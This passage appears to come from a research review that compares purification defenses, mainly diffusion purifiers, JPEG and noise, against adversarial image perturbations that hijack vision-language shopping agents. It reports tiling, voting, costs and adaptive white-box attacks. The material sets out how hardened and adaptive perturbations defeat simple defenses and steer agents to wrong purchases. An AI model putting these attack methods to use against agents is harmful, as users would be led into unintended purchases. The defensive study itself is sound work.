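where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. On ImageNet, Pei and colleagues used levels of 0.4 and 0.2. On the 0-to-255 scale, the relative noise then has a standard deviation of about 259 inside the mask and 92 outside it.

At first, the network filled the masked regions with the right texture but the wrong content. The researchers therefore add some extra noise after each step and remove it with one more run of the network.

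With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, DC scored 74.5% on clean images and 60.1% under an adaptive attack. DiffPure's best score under attack was 48.2%, at a noise level of 0.3. At 0.4, its accuracy fell to 41.7% under attack and 61.7% on clean images. For classifiers, the mask therefore seemed to allow strong noise without ruining the image.

To use DC with a VLM, Lin and colleagues built the mask from activations in the VLM's vision encoder and let it cover 15% of the page. They also tested a version that runs the network 4 times instead of 200. The other purifiers they tested were SSNI and DiffCAP, which estimate a noise level from the input.

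### Shrinking the image or cutting it into tiles

The diffusion model works on images of 256 by 256 pixels, and DC's official code shrinks every image to that size. This makes everything on the shop page 3.75 times narrower and 2.1 times shorter, so a letter 8 pixels wide and 12 tall becomes about 2 wide and 6 tall. The noise also does more damage, because it can average out over only about an eighth as many pixels in each letter.

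Qwen3-VL doesn't need the smaller image, because its vision encoder accepts images at their original resolution and produces a variable number of vectors, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A purifier can keep that resolution by tiling, which means cutting the image into overlapping squares, purifying each one and blending the overlaps. Lin and colleagues used 256-by-256-pixel tiles and started a new one every 224 pixels. At that spacing, the 960-by-540-pixel page needs five columns and three rows, or 15 tiles, because four columns would cover only 928 pixels of its width and two rows only 480 of its height.

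The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy are lost when clean images are purified. The researchers repeated each test on new questions and on pages with different kinds of products.

| Purifier | TextVQA | TextVQA, new questions | Shop | Shop, new pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, shrunken image | 35.7 | 41.5 | 16.5 | 17.3 |
| DC, tiles, 200 runs | 11.4 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| DC, tiles, 4 runs | 4.0 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
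| SSNI, tiles | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| DiffCAP, tiles | −0.8 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Low resolution can make text in images harder for a model to read, even without noise. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for a 2-billion-parameter model at two resolutions. When the resolution dropped from 896 by 896 pixels to 256 by 256, accuracy fell from 58.0% to 44.1% on TextVQA and from 59.8% to 31.9% on DocVQA, whose questions are about documents.

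The layout of the tiles mattered less than keeping the resolution. With other spacings, and with or without blending, the four-run version of DC lowered the TextVQA score by 3.1 to 7.5 points. But more overlap was not always better, since robust accuracy in the shop fell from at least 85.0% with the wider spacings to 74.2% when the tiles started every 128 pixels.

The loss with tiling was larger on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. DC lowered its TextVQA score by 58.8 points when the image was shrunk, 32.3 more than when it was tiled, which implies a loss of about 26 points with tiling. SSNI and DiffCAP lowered the same model's score by 2.1 and 0.1 points, so DC's stronger noise probably caused the larger loss. A defender can't assume that a model will read purified text well just because a related model does.

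### Combining several purified copies

The agent may answer the same question differently on different purified copies, so it needs a readout, a rule for combining its answers. One option is the majority vote that Kassis and colleagues proposed for classifiers. Another averages the model's scores for each possible answer over all copies and picks the answer with the highest average. Some of the tests instead report the agent's average accuracy on the separate copies, which estimates how well it would do with a single purification.

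By that last measure, the four-run version of DC lost 10.8 points on TextVQA. The 4.0 in the table came from a vote over 20 copies, so voting recovered more than half of the loss. The shrunken images had a vote over only 8 copies, but a gain of 7 points from voting is far too small to explain the gap of almost 32 points between shrinking and tiling. The 200-run version's loss of 11.4 points is an average over separate copies, so it did about as well as the four-run version when measured the same way.

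Voting with 20 copies takes time because the purifier has to make each copy and the VLM has to answer the question 20 times. Making one copy of a TextVQA photograph took 1.41 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU, so making 20 one after another would take about 28 seconds. With 200 runs, one copy took 63.7 seconds, so 20 would take about 21 minutes.

In the shop, four purified copies were enough because the researchers averaged the model's scores for the five product numbers. Each copy takes 1.05 seconds to purify, which adds about 4 seconds to each decision, or 42 seconds to a task with ten such steps. Purifying the copies in parallel could shorten the wait but would not reduce the total computation.

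SSNI was much slower, at 12.35 seconds per copy. In tests by Sun and colleagues, its noise estimation raised DiffPure's time per ImageNet image from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds, although they describe the estimation as lightweight.

### Comparing defenses at the same clean cost

A strong defense may protect the agent only because it also destroys much of the picture. To compare defenses fairly, Lin and colleagues matched them by how much they lowered performance on clean images. They tried JPEG at qualities from 10 to 95, bit-depth reduction to between 2 and 7 bits, and random noise with standard deviations from 1 to 32. For each method, they chose the setting with the largest drop that did not exceed the purifier's. In the shop, DC's drop was 3.0 points, so they used JPEG at quality 60, 3 bits per color, and noise with a standard deviation of 8.

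The table gives accuracy on 60 shop pages under the web-hardened perturbations, before and after the shop's own processing.

| Defense | Clean cost | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after shop processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 68.3 |
| 3 bits per color | 3.0 | 40.0 | 66.7 |
| Random noise of 8 | 2.5 | 33.8 | 65.8 |
| DC, tiles, 4 runs | 3.0 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| DC, tiles, 200 runs | 3.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
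| DC, shrunken image | 16.5 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7 | 88.3 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 31.7 | 60.0 |

DC beat the best simple method by 45 points, with a 95% interval of 31 to 56 despite the small sample of 60 pages. The simple methods had little effect. With no defense, the hardened perturbations succeeded on 37 of the 60 pages, so the agent could have been right on at most 23 (38.3%).

The matching is approximate. JPEG lowered the score by 4.0 points at quality 75 but by 3.0 at quality 60, although stronger compression is unlikely to make pages easier to understand. With 200 clean pages, such differences are probably due to chance, so the JPEG setting that truly matches DC might be somewhat different.

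That uncertainty doesn't change the ranking, because no simple setting did as well as DC, however much clean accuracy it lost. The best of them, JPEG at quality 10, kept 68.3% accuracy but lost 7.5 points of clean accuracy. A diffusion purifier with a fixed noise level of 0.3 kept 88.3% and lost 7.0 points.

DC's lead also held in the repeat tests. On 273 new pages, under the worst of eight perturbations, the four-run version of DC kept 83.2%, compared with 44.0% for the best matched method. When the perturbations were computed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures for that model under the hardened attack were 78.3% and 28.3%, respectively.

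This difference does not appear under weaker attacks. When the researchers used Seip and Hein's attack at 8/255 on their own pages, JPEG and blur kept accuracy at 95% or higher, compared with only 28% to 32% against the hardened perturbations. A defender who had tested only the weaker attack could have concluded that a diffusion purifier wasn't worth using.

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) also found simple methods inadequate. They attacked single pictures on shopping, booking and other websites with perturbations of up to 16/255, using several open models. The table gives averages in percent. Accuracy without a defense is 100% because they used only tasks that the agents could already do.

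| Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 91.9 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 89.3 | 75.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| Random noise up to 8/255 | 90.2 | 81.4 |
| Random noise up to 16/255 | 58.5 | 45.7 |

Han and colleagues did not test a diffusion purifier. The defenses they tested reduced performance on clean images much more than the noise used by Lin and colleagues did. Lin and colleagues lost only 3.4 points with noise of 16, even though their noise was stronger. The two tests used different models and pages, so a defender would have to measure the loss on clean images with the agent they plan to run.

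### JPEG and the attacker's training range

At first, stronger JPEG compression seemed to work well on TextVQA. But the attacker had hardened perturbations only for qualities from 60 to 95, so lowering the quality below 60 took the defense further outside that range. The researchers then added one perturbation hardened for qualities from 10 to 95. The table gives accuracy in percent on 126 attacked photographs at a budget of 8/255.

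| JPEG quality | Attacker prepared for 60 to 95 | Attacker also prepared for 10 to 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| 30 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| 20 | 66.9 | 57.1 |

At quality 20, a single extra perturbation lowered the agent's score by about 10 points. The attacker didn't need to know the defender's quality setting, only to prepare for a wider range of settings. Compression still helped, since the agent scored 22.8% without a defense. Against the same perturbations, DC kept 87.6%, SSNI 84.7% and DiffCAP 60.6%.

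Lin and colleagues also tested how much of JPEG's protection comes from rounding. JPEG completely removes the attacker's change $d$ to a coefficient when

$$|d| < \frac{q}{2} - |r|$$

where $q$ is the step size and $r$ is how far the clean coefficient lies from its rounded value. With a step of 26, for example, a coefficient of 55 rounds to 52, so $r$ is 3 and any change smaller than 10 disappears. For each image, they calculated the share of coefficients for which this held and compared it with accuracy. The rank correlation was only 0.19 on TextVQA and 0.26 in the shop, where 1 would be a perfect match. Rounding therefore seems to explain only a small part of which images JPEG protects.

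### Masks and estimated noise levels

DC's mask made no clear difference in the shop. Under the worst of the eight perturbations, accuracy was 87.5% with the mask and 84.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 273 new pages, the gap was 1.6 points, again within the margin of error. Extending the mask over the whole page lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points and did not improve robustness.

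The overall noise level mattered far more. The researchers ran a plain diffusion purifier on the same tiles, using one noise level for the whole page and running the network twice per tile.

| Noise level | Relative noise (0 to 255) | Clean cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 12 | 0.4 | 27.1 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 1.0 | 51.7 |
| 0.2 | 92 | 4.0 | 85.0 |
| 0.3 | 157 | 7.0 | 88.3 |
| 0.4 | 259 | 15.5 | 81.7 |

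The largest gain came between 0.1 and 0.2, where the noise grows past the attacker's limit of 64. At 0.2, the plain purifier did almost as well as DC. It needs no mask, so it doesn't need access to the VLM's internal activations.

SSNI set the noise level too low. On attacked pages its level averaged 0.048 and accuracy was 56.7%. A fixed level of 0.175 gave the same accuracy on clean pages and 75.0% on attacked ones. On the tiles covering the photo, SSNI's level was about 0.078 for clean pages and rose by less than 0.001 when the photo contained a coarse perturbation. Sun and colleagues had seen the score grow with the attacker's budget only on tiny photographs and for budgets of up to 8/255. The score network apparently does not distinguish the large, coarse patterns in the shop from ordinary picture content.

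SSNI's estimates still helped somewhat, since a fixed noise level of 0.048, SSNI's average, kept only 33.3%. SSNI probably did better because it gave the photos more noise than the rest of the page, though it did this whether or not they had been attacked. After the shop's processing weakened the perturbations, SSNI reached 88.3%, close to DC.

DiffCAP similarly stopped too early. The researchers tried five versions of its stopping rule, including one that used the VLM's own vision encoder, and none kept accuracy above 35%. DiffCAP lost almost no accuracy on clean TextVQA images, partly because it adds so little noise.

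Locating an attack can still help when the defender uses the VLM's internals. *Localize and Neutralize* measures how strongly each image vector affects the model's internal state and sets the most influential vectors to zero. This cut the success of several prompt-injection and jailbreak attacks to almost nothing, but the method needs the VLM's gradients and was not tested on these shop pages.

### Attackers who know the purifier and the page

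Lin and colleagues also gave the attacker access to the purifier and the exact page. The attacker started from the strongest grey-box perturbation and optimized it for 60 steps, averaging over two noise draws at each step. For the diffusion purifiers, the gradients passed through every denoising step and the tile blending. For JPEG, the attacker used BPDA. The researchers ran the attack with both fine and coarse perturbations and counted the worse result.

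| Defense | Pages | Grey-box accuracy | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC, tiles, 4 runs | 60 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC with 0.3 outside the mask | 60 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Fixed level of 0.2 | 60 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise of 16 | 60 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The version of DC with more noise outside the mask lost the least under the adaptive attack, keeping 23 points more than ordinary DC. On clean pages, it lost 5.3 points, 2.3 more than ordinary DC. More noise also makes the gradients less reliable, so part of its lead under the adaptive attack may come from the attack being weaker.

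The researchers call these accuracies upper bounds, and their checks support that. When they continued the attack for 180 steps and added a restart, accuracy with the fixed level of 0.2 fell from 95% to 80% on 20 pages, so the shorter attack had missed some failures. DC's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.0% on the same pages. However, these pages were apparently easier to defend, since DC's accuracy on the full set was 57.5%. The researchers did not report this check for the version with more noise.

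They also looked for gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a defense appear stronger than it is. Accuracy should not rise as the attacker's budget grows, because a larger budget allows every smaller change too. On ten pages, accuracy was:

| Budget | DC, tiles, 4 runs | Fixed level of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70 | 80 |
| 16/255 | 70 | 80 |
| 24/255 | 75 | 75 |
| 128/255 | 30 | 35 |

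DC's rise from 70% to 75% is a difference of half a page and means little. The last row is more worrying because the attack probably missed perturbations that would have worked. An attacker who can change every value by half the brightness range could almost draw the requested product on the wrong card, yet the agent still chose correctly about a third of the time. Ten pages are too few to estimate how many such perturbations the attack missed.

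Unlike a real seller, this attacker knew which products would appear next to the attacked one. A real seller's lack of that knowledge may not protect the agent much. Han and colleagues optimized their images over many page arrangements, and on three of four kinds of website the success rate was only 1.6 to 4.8 points lower on unseen arrangements.

### From test pages to real agents

The shop pages may also have favored the diffusion purifiers, because the product photos and the diffusion model's training images both came from ImageNet. Real product photos, with packaging, labels and small print, could lose more detail.

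Each test ended after one choice, but a real agent has to complete a whole purchase. Han and colleagues found that a wrong choice usually leads to the outcome the attacker wants. In runs on 13 public websites, the attack succeeded at the chosen step 90.0% of the time, and 86.9% of all runs ended in the attacker's intended outcome, such as a purchase or a booking. Purification mistakes could also add up over a task. If a purifier independently made 3% of clean decisions wrong, a task with ten such decisions would fail about 26% of the time, unless the agent caught and corrected some of the errors.

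Both models in the study belong to the Qwen family, so models with other vision encoders may respond differently to purified tiles. The study also tested only attacks meant to cause a wrong product choice or a wrong answer, not jailbreaks, so an agent that picks the right product after purification might still comply with a harmful request.
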